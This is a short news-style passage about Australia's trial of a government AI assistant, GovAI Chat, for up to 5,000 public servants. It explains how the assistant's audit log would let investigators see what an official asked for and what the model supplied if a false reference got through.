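Unlike a ban, the DTA's approach can also help investigators trace a false reference. In April 2026, Australia began testing its own assistant, GovAI Chat, in a trial open to up to 5,000 public servants. The system keeps an audit log, so if staff use it instead of their private accounts and a false reference still gets through, investigators will be able to see what the official asked for and what the model supplied.
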